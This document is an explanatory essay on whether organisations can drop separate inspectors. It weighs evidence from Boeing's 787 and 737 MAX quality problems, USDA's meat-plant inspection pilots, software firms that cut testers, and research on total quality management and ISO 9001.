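In 2020 Boeing began to find gaps in 787 fuselages that its inspections had missed. It delivered almost no 787s between that autumn and August 2022. In December 2021 the FAA ordered inspections of some 787s already delivered, according to *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024). The following February the FAA said its own inspectors would keep doing the final inspection of new 787s until Boeing's quality control was consistent. Gonzalez-Beltran left Boeing after the gaps became known.

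Gates does not say whether the plan had removed a check that would have found the gaps, so the timing alone does not show that the plan was to blame. Boeing may already have let inspection decline at its South Carolina plant, where it also built the 787, before Quality Transformation existed. John Barnett, who worked there until 2017, testified that he at times saw one inspector trying to cover 50 to 100 mechanics, compared with one for every nine at the Seattle-area factories he had left in 2010.

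### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an exit. The four bolts that should have held it in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The federal accident investigators' report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (NTSB, 2025), reconstructs how this happened.

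The events began with a successful inspection. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had sent Boeing a fuselage with damaged rivets beside the plug. On 6 September 2023 a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff checked the rivets and wrote that they were "just painted over". Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing rejected that as well.

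To replace the rivets properly, somebody had to open the plug and take out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required an inspector to sign them off. An entry in the company's tracking system on 17 September said that this record had to be written first, but nobody wrote it. The employee who usually opened door plugs was on leave on 18 September, when somebody opened this one, and no member of the door team was on duty the following evening, when somebody closed it. On 20 September, after wall panels had covered the place where the bolts should have been, an inspector gave the job final approval. She later said that this had meant checking that every listed step had a signature, without looking at the aircraft.

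Boeing still employed inspectors on this line and required them to inspect a reopened plug. But the inspection depended on a record that the workers who opened the plug were supposed to create, and without that record it did not happen. The workers' mistake and the inspector's miss were perfectly correlated because both came from the same missing record. More inspectors reading the same paperwork would also have missed the problem, while one who looked at the plug before the panels went on might have noticed that the bolts were missing.

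The accident is therefore weak evidence about Quality Transformation. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It found that Boeing had revised its instructions for removing parts 11 times between 2013 and 2023 without fixing the problem, which existed well before the plan. One FAA official told investigators that the inspection cuts of 2019 and 2020 "could have been impactful" for quality, but this is only an opinion.

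Signed paperwork was unreliable elsewhere at Boeing, too. In April 2024 the company told the FAA that it might not have completed required inspections of the electrical grounding where the wings join the fuselage on some 787s, and the FAA opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified the records. For the door plug, Boeing has designed a fix that needs no paperwork. Extra devices prevent workers from fitting the wall panels until the plug is secure, and lanyards keep removed bolts hanging in plain view.

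### More inspectors after 2024

After the accident, Boeing reversed course. On 25 January 2024 it told Spirit that it would inspect every 737 fuselage before it left the factory in Wichita, Kansas, and five weeks later the two companies had a checkpoint that could take seven fuselages at once. In 2026 Boeing executive Ihssane Mounir said defects from Spirit had fallen by roughly 60% since the added inspections began, according to Ryan's *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, a web page updated in July 2026, separately reports that defects in 737 fuselage assembly were down by an average of 40% compared with 2025. Boeing attributes this drop to more inspection points and a new process for customers to approve quality.

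These falls are easier to believe than the one in 2018, because adding inspectors would normally raise the number of recorded defects. Their meaning depends on where Boeing counts defects. If it counts those in fuselages that reach its own factory in Renton, near Seattle, an inspector in Wichita who caught 60% of them would account for the whole improvement, even if Spirit's workers made as many mistakes as before. If it counts defects as they arise, the workers have improved. Neither source specifies which method Boeing uses. The distinction hardly matters to passengers, but a firm that later wants to remove the inspectors needs to know whether the workers have improved.

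Boeing made many other changes, so nobody can say how much of the 60% or the 40% is due to the inspectors. It bought Spirit, expanded training, released more than 10,000 simplified sets of work instructions and halved the amount of unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory. The FAA limited 737 production to 38 a month, compared with as many as 52 in 2018, which should have left more time for each aircraft. But in a May 2024 survey of about 2,100 production staff, only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

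One comparison at Boeing does hold most of these things constant. From September 2025, the company and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates that declare some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft airworthy. Over eight months the FAA saw comparable production quality whoever issued them, then returned the job to Boeing. The same workers built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so differences in training or design cannot have hidden an effect. But the comparison tested only who does the last review, at a company that knew the regulator was watching closely, so we can learn little from it about what happens when mechanics check their own work and nobody else checks it afterward.

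Boeing still hopes to remove the new checkpoint in Wichita. Doug Ackerman, its vice president of quality, says in Rosenblatt's *Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches* that inspection should happen as close to the original work as possible, so that people hear about a defect soon after they cause it. Deming held the same view. Ackerman would remove the checkpoint only once the data showed that the inspections had moved back into production, where inspectors would still carry them out. Boeing would also keep inspecting every fuselage when it arrives in Renton, so people who do not work in Wichita would count the defects that Wichita missed.

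## Meat plants and software companies that gave up separate inspectors

Most of Boeing's figures compare one year with another, so it is hard to separate the effect of removing inspectors from everything else that changed. The data from American slaughterhouses are closer to a side-by-side comparison. From the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture let some plants use their own employees for work that government inspectors did elsewhere, and it collected data on both groups for more than a decade. Software companies made a more drastic change and measured it much less, but they could often withdraw a bad product within minutes, which meat plants and aircraft factories cannot do.

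### Who inspected the chickens

American law requires a government inspector to examine every carcass. On a traditional chicken line running at 91 birds a minute, three inspectors stood at fixed stations and each checked about 35 birds a minute, according to *Food Safety* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Each inspector had less than two seconds to look over the skin, cavity and organs and decide whether to condemn the bird, send it for trimming or let it pass.

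In the pilot, plant employees called sorters took over this first look. One government inspector stayed at the end of the line, just before the chiller, and looked at every bird the sorters had let through. A second inspector, who was free to move around, checked how the plant controlled contamination. This inspector also pulled 80 of the more than 43,000 birds a line processed per shift for closer examination, compared with 20 under the traditional system.

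The department had wanted to take all its inspectors off the line. Their union sued, and in June 2000 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow company employees to do the inspecting. The department then put one inspector back on each chicken line. In the pilot's hog plants, government inspectors kept three stations, for heads, organs and carcasses, where they inspected what the sorters had passed. So the pilot never tested self-inspection alone. Across 14 chicken and hog plants, the number of inspectors on the slaughter floor fell by only 22%, from 259 to 202.

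The department had a good argument for the change. Line inspectors work by sight, touch and smell, so they cannot detect *Salmonella*, and much of what they do find, such as bruises and feathers, rarely makes anyone ill. An inspector who leaves the line can spend the day checking cleaning and contamination controls and taking samples for the laboratory. This is Deming's case against mass inspection, except that the inspectors who left the line stayed in the plant and still worked for the government.

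### The experiment the department turned down

Sixteen chicken plants volunteered. Before they changed anything, the Research Triangle Institute, a contractor, had veterinarians at each plant examine about 2,000 birds that had already passed government inspection. This was a sound way to start, because it measured the defects that inspectors had missed. The department used the results to set limits on quality defects at the level of the plant that ranked 12th out of 16. The limits were not always strict. A plant could meet the one for feathers and similar defects even if 80% of its birds had them.

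The contractor measured again after the sorters took over, but by then five of the 16 plants had dropped out. The study had no control group, though GAO pointed out that the five dropouts could have served as one. Managers at two large plants had offered a better comparison, in which half their slaughter lines would run under each system. Management and season would have been the same for both halves, and only the inspection would have differed. The department refused because it thought running two systems in one plant would be too difficult, and both plants left.

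Without that comparison, many things could explain a change. Most of the plants had installed new brushes, washes or antimicrobial rinses between the two measurements. *Salmonella* also varies with the season, but the contractor sampled bacteria for only about six weeks at a time, and nobody collected samples from January to April.

*Salmonella* got worse at five of the 11 remaining plants, improved at two and stayed about the same at four. Visible faecal contamination improved at four plants and worsened at none, while feathers and similar defects got worse at seven. An early summary from FSIS, the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service, was more encouraging, but it covered only seven plants. It reported *Salmonella* on 5.5% of birds under the pilot, compared with 6.1% before.

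The results also depended on who did the measuring. In the contractor's data, three of 11 plants met six of the department's seven standards for visible defects, compared with seven of 10 in data from the department's own inspectors. Neither the contractor nor the department had a stake in a plant's profits, but the department was testing a system it already hoped to introduce nationwide.

Records of faecal contamination rose sharply at several plants, one of which received 469 in ten months. The department replied that its inspectors were now checking four times as many birds. That cannot fully explain the increase, because records at one plant rose more than twentyfold.

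The department did not require the sorters to have any training, and classroom teaching ranged from four hours at one plant to 80 at another. Australia, which ran a similar scheme, required about 600 hours of training and a government licence. Canada made its sorters requalify every six months. Australia also compared three plants that made the change with three that did not.

Even so, 71% of the government inspectors and veterinarians whom GAO surveyed at pilot plants thought the new system was as safe as the old one or somewhat safer. They had seen both systems, so their opinion is some evidence, although most of the inspectors had been promoted under the pilot. About 60% of those surveyed thought the lines ran too fast to ensure safety.

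### Twenty pilot plants against 64 others

The department published a larger comparison in 2011. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) set the 20 chicken plants then in the pilot against 64 traditional plants of similar size and speed in the same regions. These are the shares of samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*:

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
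| 20 pilot plants | 9.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 64 similar traditional plants | 10.8% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The pilot plants did significantly better in the first three years, and there was no significant difference in the last two. FSIS concluded that the pilot system was at least as safe as the traditional one. But the traditional plants improved more over the five years, without changing who did the inspecting.

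The table may not support even that conclusion. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that the plants sampled changed from year to year, and officials could not say how many plants each year's figure covered. The department took 3,935 samples from the pilot group in 2006 and 1,390 in 2010. The pilot plants' early advantage could also have come entirely from a separate *Salmonella* programme they had to join, in which they ran their own tests and had to show the department that they had contamination under control.

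Volunteering probably also made the pilot's results look better than they should. A manager who expects to do well is more likely to sign up, and a plant that does badly can leave. Matching plants on size, speed and region does not correct for this. If better-run plants joined the pilot and still did only as well as the others, the new system may have been slightly worse than the old one. But pilot plants ran their lines faster, at an average of 131 birds a minute compared with 115, so doing as well as the others may have been an achievement. The data are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

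The evidence on faecal contamination was mixed. In 2010 inspectors recorded a violation in 0.73% of the relevant checks at pilot plants, about half the 1.49% at traditional plants. But pilot plants had more than three times as many checks, so they averaged about 77 violations each, compared with 49 at traditional plants. The rate is the fairer measure. However, when FSIS ran a regression that allowed for the number of checks, it found no significant difference in the number of violations.

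The most revealing figures in the evaluation concern the government inspector at the end of the line. Over two years these inspectors looked at 2.97 billion birds and found visible faeces on 26,815 of them, or 0.0009%. Their colleagues, who took sampled birds off the line just before that point and spent up to a minute on each, found it on 0.08%. If the samples were typical, then

contaminated birds reaching the last inspector = 2.97 billion × 0.00078 ≈ 2.3 million

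detection rate = 26,815 / 2.3 million ≈ 1.2%

The inspector at the end of the line was apparently missing almost 99% of the contaminated birds. At 131 birds a minute, an inspector has less than half a second for each one. The true detection rate may be higher, since line inspectors did not write formal violation records at that point and may not have counted every bird they removed. Not all the birds they missed reached shops contaminated, because every plant had another control for faecal contamination further on. FSIS cited the same figures as evidence that its line inspectors could do the job, and decided that a second inspector was unnecessary.

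A firm that drops a check with a detection rate of 1% loses almost nothing. Traditional inspectors had about four times as long per bird and presumably found more, but nobody measured their detection rate in the same way. If it was also low, that would explain why moving them made so little difference to contamination. The pilot would then be evidence that hurried visual inspection is weak, but very little evidence about what happens when a firm gives up a good inspector.

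### Five hog plants

The hog pilot was too small to show much. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) compared five pilot plants with 21 others of similar size and speed. *Salmonella* turned up in 0.69% of samples from the pilot plants and 1.35% from the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.55). FSIS also reported a highly significant advantage over the 3.05% rate for all 147 traditional plants in its survey. But the 21 similar plants were also well below that rate, so much of the gap probably came from the kind of plant and not from the pilot.

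From 2006 to 2010, violation rates for public health rules were 1.2 times higher at pilot plants than at traditional plants. In 2012 and 2013, they were about 1.1 times higher at the traditional plants.

In 2012 and 2013, 0.15% of the pilot plants' samples contained illegal levels of drugs or other chemicals, compared with 0.76% at the traditional plants. Antibiotic residues come mainly from how farmers treat their animals, so changing who did the sorting probably didn't reduce them by four fifths. More likely, the pilot plants bought from better farms or selected their animals more carefully. Those habits may have improved their other results too, which is a reason for caution about the whole comparison.

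The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was harsher. A May 2013 audit found that three of the ten hog plants with the most violation records were pilot plants, according to Meat+Poultry's *FSIS does not deter repeat FMIA violators*. One of them topped the list, with nearly 50% more records than the next plant. But pilot plants were large and had more checks, so they would have had more records even if they were no dirtier than other plants. Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says* put the national total at 44,128 records over the period, covering both trivial and serious violations.

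The same audit gives little reason to idealise the old system. beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service* quotes the report as finding that, at eight of the 30 plants the auditors visited, government inspectors did not always examine the organs properly, or failed to act on violations. These lapses occurred even though the inspectors did not answer to the plant and could stop its production.

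### From pilot to national rules

In 2014 the department gave plants nationwide the option of adopting the chicken and turkey version. FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) relied partly on the pilot and argued that checks away from the line do more for food safety. The department had never published an evaluation of the five turkey plants because there were too few. After GAO criticised the evidence, USDA's *Full Disclosure* (2013) replied that the auditors had made only two recommendations and had not discredited the plan.

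The proposed version also dropped the limits on quality defects and instead required plants to keep records showing their birds were fit to cook. Those limits had been one of the few ways to compare a plant under the new system with one under the old. By June 2020, 140 poultry plants had converted to the new system, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report flags update of hog inspections*.

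The hog version, which followed in 2019, limited the government to three inspectors on each line, while comparable traditional plants had seven, and removed the speed limit of 1,106 hogs an hour. The pilot offered little evidence about much faster lines, since its five plants had averaged 1,099 an hour, according to *Quantitative Bio-Mapping of Salmonella and Indicator Organisms at Different Stages*. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* (2020), which did not cover food safety, found that the department had not taken adequate steps to check whether its data on worker injuries were reliable. In 2021 a federal court struck down the removal of the speed limit because the department had not properly considered the effect on workers.

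Independent studies of contamination provide a little more evidence. *Bio-Mapping Indicators and Pathogen Loads in a Commercial Broiler Processing Facility* examined a plant allowed to run at 175 birds a minute under the 2014 system. It found very low levels of *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, another common cause of food poisoning, on chilled birds. This shows that a fast plant with several antimicrobial treatments can produce clean chicken, but the study covered only one plant and did not compare it with plants under traditional inspection.

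*Microbiological Quality of Pig Carcasses in a Slaughterhouse under Risk-Based Inspection System*, a study of one slaughterhouse, did make that comparison. It found no difference in *Salmonella* but lower counts of other bacteria under the newer system, and suggested that this was because inspectors handled the carcasses less and no longer cut into the lymph nodes. Traditional inspectors may have been spreading some of the contamination they were there to prevent. Reading software code doesn't carry this risk, but any check that involves taking the product apart does.

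In March 2025 the department extended the permits that let some plants run faster, and said it would write permanent rules. A month later it withdrew a proposal to keep raw poultry with high levels of *Salmonella* off the market. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because the best argument for moving inspectors off the line is that the government can judge a plant by its results, and an enforceable limit on *Salmonella* would have given those results consequences. In July 2026 line speeds and *Salmonella* reform were both still on the agenda of Mindy Brashears, the department's head of food safety, according to Johnson's *Q&A*. Southeast AgNET's *Examples of USDA Efforts in Support of Presidential Executive Orders* (2026) reported that in October she was discussing plans to modernise inspection regulations.

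### Microsoft's testers

For decades Microsoft employed large numbers of software testers, who had their own job title and career path. In July 2014, as the company began its largest round of layoffs, chief executive Satya Nadella told Bloomberg that it often made sense for developers to test and fix their own work. Over the following months many groups merged the two jobs. Some testers became developers and others left.

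The group that makes Microsoft's online tools for programmers later described in *Shift testing left with unit tests* how it replaced about 27,000 automated tests it had inherited. Those tests were slow and often failed for reasons unrelated to real bugs. Over about two and a half years, developers substituted much smaller tests that each check one piece of code. They could then run tens of thousands of these within minutes, before adding a change to the shared product. A developer would learn about a mistake while still working on the code, just as the machine operators at Endicott could correct a bad setting after the first part.

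This is Microsoft's own account of a success, and it describes a service that runs on Microsoft's computers, while Windows runs on hundreds of millions of other people's machines, with many different combinations of hardware and programs. The company made up for having fewer Windows testers partly by collecting automatic error reports and by having millions of volunteers try early versions through the Windows Insider programme.

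On 2 October 2018 Microsoft released a Windows update that deleted some users' documents and photos. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another place. An earlier update had left some people who did this with empty duplicate folders, and they complained. Developers wrote code to remove the duplicates, but in some cases the old folder still had files in it, and the update deleted those too.

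Microsoft stopped the update within days and put the rate of reported cases at one in 10,000 installations. Only people who had looked for the update had received it by then, so the gradual release prevented a much bigger loss. The company released a corrected version in November.

Some Insiders had reported missing files months earlier, but few other volunteers had voted for their reports. Nobody whose job was to investigate picked these rare but severe reports out of thousands of common, trivial ones, so Microsoft overlooked a defect its volunteers had already found. It then added a way for people to say how serious a problem was.

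Peter Bright of Ars Technica argued at the time that code that deletes files plainly needed a test with files in the folder, and that either nobody had written one or somebody had ignored the result. A tester whose job was to think of ways to break the feature might well have run such a test and caught the bug. But Windows updates had also caused serious trouble when Microsoft still had its testers, and nobody has published comparable counts of the bugs that reached users before and after 2014. In a November 2018 article on Windows quality, Microsoft executive Michael Fortin wrote that customer reports of problems had been falling, but he was responsible for that quality, and the number of reports also depends on how many people bother to make one.

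### Yahoo's missing net

Yahoo went further and stopped passing finished code to a quality assurance team, executives told IEEE Spectrum for its December 2015 article *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*. Engineers' changes went straight to users once they had passed automated tests. The executives said this reduced errors and sped up development. Engineers who knew that nobody would check their work afterwards took more care, and they automated checks that people used to do by hand.

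Juran would have predicted that effect. The opposite happened at Boeing, where mechanics often did not know that an inspector had gone, whereas Yahoo's engineers could hardly have missed the change. However, the evidence from Yahoo comes from the people who ordered the change, and they published no error counts that an outsider could check. Yahoo's decline after Verizon bought its main business in 2017 is not useful evidence either way, because the company had been losing ground to Google and Facebook for years. The enormous data thefts of 2013 and 2014 are not useful evidence either, because they happened before the change or around the time it began.

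### What the DORA surveys found

Neither company had a comparison group. The closest substitute is data from DORA, a research programme that has surveyed software workers since 2014 and now belongs to Google. Its founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, summarised the first four years and some 23,000 responses in *Accelerate* (2018). They judged each team by how often it released software, how long a change took to reach users, how many changes caused a failure and how quickly the team recovered.

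Teams whose developers wrote and maintained their own automated tests tended to do better. There was no such link when a separate quality department or a contractor wrote most of the tests. The researchers thought that developers who have to test their own code write code that is easier to test and take better care of the tests. They said explicitly that they were not recommending getting rid of testers, who they thought should work alongside developers and explore the product for problems that automated tests miss.

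DORA's findings on outside approval are harder to reconcile with the case for separate inspectors. Teams that needed a manager or committee outside the team to approve each change released less often, took longer to deliver changes and recovered more slowly from failures, yet their failure rate was no lower. DORA's 2019 report found that such teams were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

These correlations are based on what people said about their own teams. DORA recruited respondents largely through professional networks, and many of them probably knew which answers a modern team was supposed to give. Poor performance may also be the cause of approval committees rather than the result. A bank that has had several bad failures is likely to set one up, and a manager may be less willing to impose one on a team that never causes trouble.

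These committees usually read a description of the change and do not test the software. Like the Boeing inspector who confirmed that every step had a signature, they could be expected to catch little. The surveys are therefore evidence against approval by people who are far from the work and have not examined it, but much weaker evidence against an outsider who runs the program and tries to break it. *Accelerate* recommends that another developer review each change before automated tests run on it, so its alternative is not pure self-inspection either.

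### When a company can take it back

Software companies could do without some inspectors because a defect that reaches users often does little harm. A modern online service may change many times a day, a few lines at a time. The company sends each change to a small share of users first and watches for errors. If something goes wrong, engineers restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. Because each change is only a few lines, they also know where to look for the cause.

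Suppose a service has a million users and a new release fails for one in 20 of them. Releasing it to everyone would cause 50,000 failures. Releasing it to 1% of users first causes 500, which is more than enough to reveal the problem, and the company can roll the release back before it fails for the other 49,500 people. Each defect then costs the company about a hundredth as much, so under Deming's cost rule it can justify far less inspection.

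A trial group is less likely to reveal rare faults. If the release fails for one user in 10,000, about the rate at which the Windows update destroyed files, a trial group of 10,000 people will have one case on average. There is a 37% chance that it will have none, and a single complaint is easy to miss. The company would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one case.

A rollback also cannot undo harm that has already happened. Microsoft withdrew its update, but that did not bring back anyone's lost photographs. A rollback cannot make a leaked password secret again or recover a payment to a thief either.

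Sometimes a software fault prevents a computer from receiving the fix. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike had an automated check for updates of this kind, but a bug in the check let the faulty one through. The company also released these updates to all customers at once, because it wanted to protect them from new threats as soon as possible. Afterwards it introduced staged releases and hired two outside firms to review its code and its quality process.

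Keeping releases small also takes restraint. DORA's 2024 report found that teams that used AI more had less stable software, and suggested that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code at once, so each change gets bigger. A large change is harder to review, and when it fails, engineers have more code to search for the cause.

Rollback works best when harm is frequent, visible and quick to appear. The harm from chicken contaminated with *Salmonella* is none of these. Most packs make nobody ill, the bacteria are invisible, and people who fall sick may do so days later and seldom learn which plant was responsible. A meat company can recall chicken that is still in the shops, but not chicken that people have already eaten.

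## What total quality management achieved, and where it was adopted in name only

A firm that sells contaminated chicken or faulty switches may not know how many defects reach its customers, and has little reason to publish the number if it does. Researchers studying whether TQM worked across whole industries therefore used share prices and figures that listed companies have to publish, such as profits and sales. These measures show whether TQM was good business, but they are a poor guide to rare or hidden defects, because a firm can earn good profits for years before such a defect is discovered.

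### Award winners and similar firms

In 1991 Vinod Singhal of the Georgia Institute of Technology read about a company that had won a quality award. Its shares had risen that day although the market fell. Singhal and Kevin Hendricks, of the College of William and Mary, then spent seven years studying nearly 600 listed companies that had won such awards, three quarters of them manufacturers. The awards came from about 140 bodies, including the national Baldrige programme, American states, and carmakers that give them to their suppliers.

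Hendricks and Singhal treated an award as a sign that a firm had implemented TQM effectively, and compared the winners with firms of similar size in similar industries. They expected winners to do worse while introducing TQM because of the cost, but the two groups performed about equally well from six years to one year before the first award. Over the next five years the winners outperformed the other firms, according to Quality Digest, which prepared its account with Singhal's help.

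| Change over five years | Award winners | Similar firms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | +91% | +43% |
| Sales | +69% | +32% |
| Total assets | +79% | +37% |
| Employees | +23% | +7% |

The typical winner gained less than these averages suggest. Hendricks and Singhal's *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997) covers ten years, ending three years after the award. Winners' operating income grew 107% more than that of the control firms on average, but only 48% more at the median. Their sales grew 64% more on average and 24% more at the median. A minority of very successful firms evidently pulled the averages up.

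Most of the winners' lead came from growth. Operating income per dollar of sales rose by about 13% at the winners (1.91/1.69) and 8% at the other firms (1.43/1.32), and operating income per dollar of assets rose by about 7% and 4%. These are rough estimates, made by dividing one average in the table by another. The 1997 paper also found only weak evidence that winners controlled their costs better, although the quality movement had promised that preventing defects would save money. Sales per employee rose faster at the winners, by 37% compared with 23%, but the winners had also increased their capital spending more in the years before the award, and new equipment lets each employee produce more with or without TQM.

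Customers may have bought more from the winners because their products had improved, or because the award itself brought in business. The difference between types of award counts against the second explanation. Winners of independent awards such as the Baldrige beat their controls on operating income by 73%, while winners of supplier awards beat theirs by only 33%. A carmaker that gives a supplier a prize presumably gives it orders too, so if those orders explained the results, winners of supplier awards should have done better than winners of independent ones.

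Share prices showed the same pattern. *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, also by Hendricks and Singhal, found no difference between award winners and matched firms during the five years of implementation. Over the next five years, winners' shares did 38% to 46% better, depending on the control group. *Total quality beyond North America* applied the same method to European award winners and found that they also outperformed.

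### What an award selects for

A sample of award winners includes only firms whose TQM programmes went well. A manager deciding whether to start one would also want to know about firms that spent three years on TQM, saw no improvement and dropped it.

Award winners may also have been better firms to begin with. Suppose TQM has no effect, and half the firms in an industry have good managers and raise their income by 90% over five years, while the other half raise theirs by 40%. If the well-managed firms win four awards out of five, the winners' income will rise by 80% on average (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), compared with 65% for a control group drawn from the whole industry. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a 15-percentage-point advantage that TQM did not cause.

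Hendricks and Singhal partly answer the objection that the winners had been better firms all along, because the winners were not ahead in the years before the award. However, a firm might have grown because it hired a good chief executive or launched a popular product shortly before it won.

Corredor and Goñi (2010), in *TQM and Performance*, looked harder at the problem. They took 80 Spanish firms that had won quality awards between 1997 and 2003 and matched each with nine firms of similar size in the same sector. Using accounts from 1994 to 2006, they estimated a model of this form for seven financial measures, such as return on assets:

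performance this year = a + b × (performance last year) + c × (size) + d × (award)

The term for last year's performance accounts for the tendency of profitable firms to stay profitable. The award term, d, then shows whether a winner did better than expected from its own history. Corredor and Goñi tested it separately for the year before the award, the year of the award and the year after.

Corredor and Goñi found no general gain from TQM. Early adopters did benefit, most of all in the year after the award, but late adopters did not. The winners had not necessarily outperformed other firms before adopting TQM, which counts against the idea that awards simply go to firms that were already ahead. Other studies disagree. York and Miree, whom Corredor and Goñi cite, found that award winners were already outperforming their competitors before they adopted TQM.

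The Spanish study tests for a jump in a single year, so it could miss a slow improvement of the kind Hendricks and Singhal reported. Still, its main result is hard to reconcile with TQM promoters' common claim that the programme will help any firm that adopts it.

The least favorable result comes from Japan, where *Can winners be losers?* studied large manufacturers that had won the Deming Prize, the country's main quality award. For the vast majority, winning was associated with worse performance afterwards, though a minority did better. The paper suggests that firms competing for an award may strain their resources or focus too narrowly on winning. Another possibility is that firms tend to apply when they are doing unusually well and then return to normal, in which case the prize did no harm but was a poor sign of lasting success.

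### Which parts of TQM mattered

*The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance* (Easton and Jarrell, 1998) avoided some of these problems by selecting firms that had begun TQM, whether or not they later won an award. It compared each of 108 firms that started between 1981 and 1991 with an estimate of how that firm would have performed without TQM. Accounting results and stock returns both improved, and the improvement was consistently stronger at firms with more advanced TQM systems. Easton and Jarrell also tested whether job cuts explained the gains, and the data did not support that explanation.

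Firms with more advanced TQM systems gained more, which is some evidence that TQM works. But well-run firms are likely to carry out any programme more thoroughly, so good management may explain both the advanced systems and the gains.

The definition of TQM in this research was demanding. Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM?* lists the nine criteria from a later version of Easton and Jarrell's study. They include company-wide improvement of processes, decisions based on data, widespread employee involvement, close work with suppliers, and senior managers who treat quality as central to the firm's strategy. One criterion calls for preventing problems, and another favours making decisions close to the work. None requires a firm to move or dismiss its inspectors. A firm could meet all nine and keep a large inspection department, so the financial gains from TQM are not evidence that separate inspectors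 are unnecessary.

Powell (1995), in *Total quality management as competitive advantage*, examined which elements of TQM gave firms an advantage. Most of the features associated with TQM, such as quality training, process improvement and benchmarking (comparing one's methods with those of leading firms), generally did not. An open culture, employee empowerment and executive commitment could give firms an advantage, and Powell concluded that firms with these qualities could outperform competitors with or without TQM.

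Powell was studying advantage over competitors, so his result doesn't show that the tools are useless. If every firm in an industry adopts control charts and halves its defects, customers get much better products but no firm gains an advantage. Tools are easier to copy than an open culture, so culture will tend to be more strongly linked to competitive advantage even when the tools work. Managers may also be more likely to call their firm's culture open and its executives committed when the firm is profitable than after a bad year.

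Still, Powell's conclusion fits the car plants, where quality was more closely related to the treatment of workers than to stocks and repair space. *The role of the reward system* similarly found that firms that used TQM practices more reported better performance, but firms that talked more about quality in their strategy documents and discussions did not. The link between practices and performance was stronger where employees had profit sharing, job security or similar rewards. People who share in the gains have a reason to look for defects, and MacDuffie and Krafcik also thought secure employment was probably essential.

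More recent reviews have not settled the matter. Garcia Fernandez and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on quality management and innovation and found a positive relationship with operational and financial performance. But a review inherits the weaknesses of the studies it collects, including any tendency to study winners. *Re-examining the quality management and firm performance relationships* (2024), a meta-analysis, calls the evidence outside Japan "paradoxical" and investigates whether differences in national culture could explain it. The evidence inside Japan is not straightforward either, given the record of the Deming Prize winners.

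### ISO 9001

Most firms never compete for a quality award, but many are certified to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management systems. A company sets out how it controls quality, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside auditor then checks the system against the standard and certifies it. The certificate covers the system, not any particular product.

Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared nearly 1,000 California companies, some certified and others similar but without the standard. The certified firms were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the certified firms. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

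As with the chicken plants, matching cannot correct for what managers know about their own prospects. A firm that expects to close next year is unlikely to spend money on certification, and a firm that has just found a big new customer may need a certificate to keep that customer. Both would make certified firms look more durable, even if the standard changed nothing about how they worked. The injury figures, which showed a small effect, are less open to this objection because few firms seek a quality certificate expecting fewer accidents.

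If customers insist on certification, it can also raise sales without raising quality. A firm can therefore get much of what it wants from the standard as soon as it passes the audit, whatever happens to the work afterwards.

### Hospitals that copied the standard form

Kolesar complained in 1995 that senior managers at American companies praised their total quality programmes while the companies practised only parts of them. Hendricks and Singhal, who thought total quality management worked, agreed that most firms claimed to have it and few had implemented it effectively. In the extreme case, called symbolic adoption, an organisation takes on a programme's name, documents and meetings without changing how it does its work.

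The largest study of how this happens is Westphal, Gulati and Shortell's *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997). It covered more than 2,700 American hospitals, using a survey and archival records to compare early adopters of TQM with later ones. Early adopters tailored the practices to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the version that had become standard, and they gained legitimacy, meaning that others regarded them as properly run.

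Managers' reasons for adopting TQM depend on when they adopt it. If a hospital adopts it before its neighbours, its managers have no model to copy and won't impress anyone by adopting it. They have probably chosen the programme to solve a particular problem, perhaps long waits for laboratory results, and they keep the parts that help. Once most hospitals have TQM, managers at a hospital without it have to explain why. Their safest choice is to adopt what everyone else has, because outsiders will recognise it.

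Corredor and Goñi found the same pattern in Spanish firms, where pioneers gained and latecomers did not. Symbolic adoption is only one possible reason. The organisations with the most to gain may have adopted total quality management first. In a competitive industry, pioneers may also have gained by taking customers from rivals, which latecomers could not repeat however sincere their efforts. The hospital study is stronger evidence than the Spanish one that symbolic adoption mattered, because it examined the form each programme took as well as when it was adopted.

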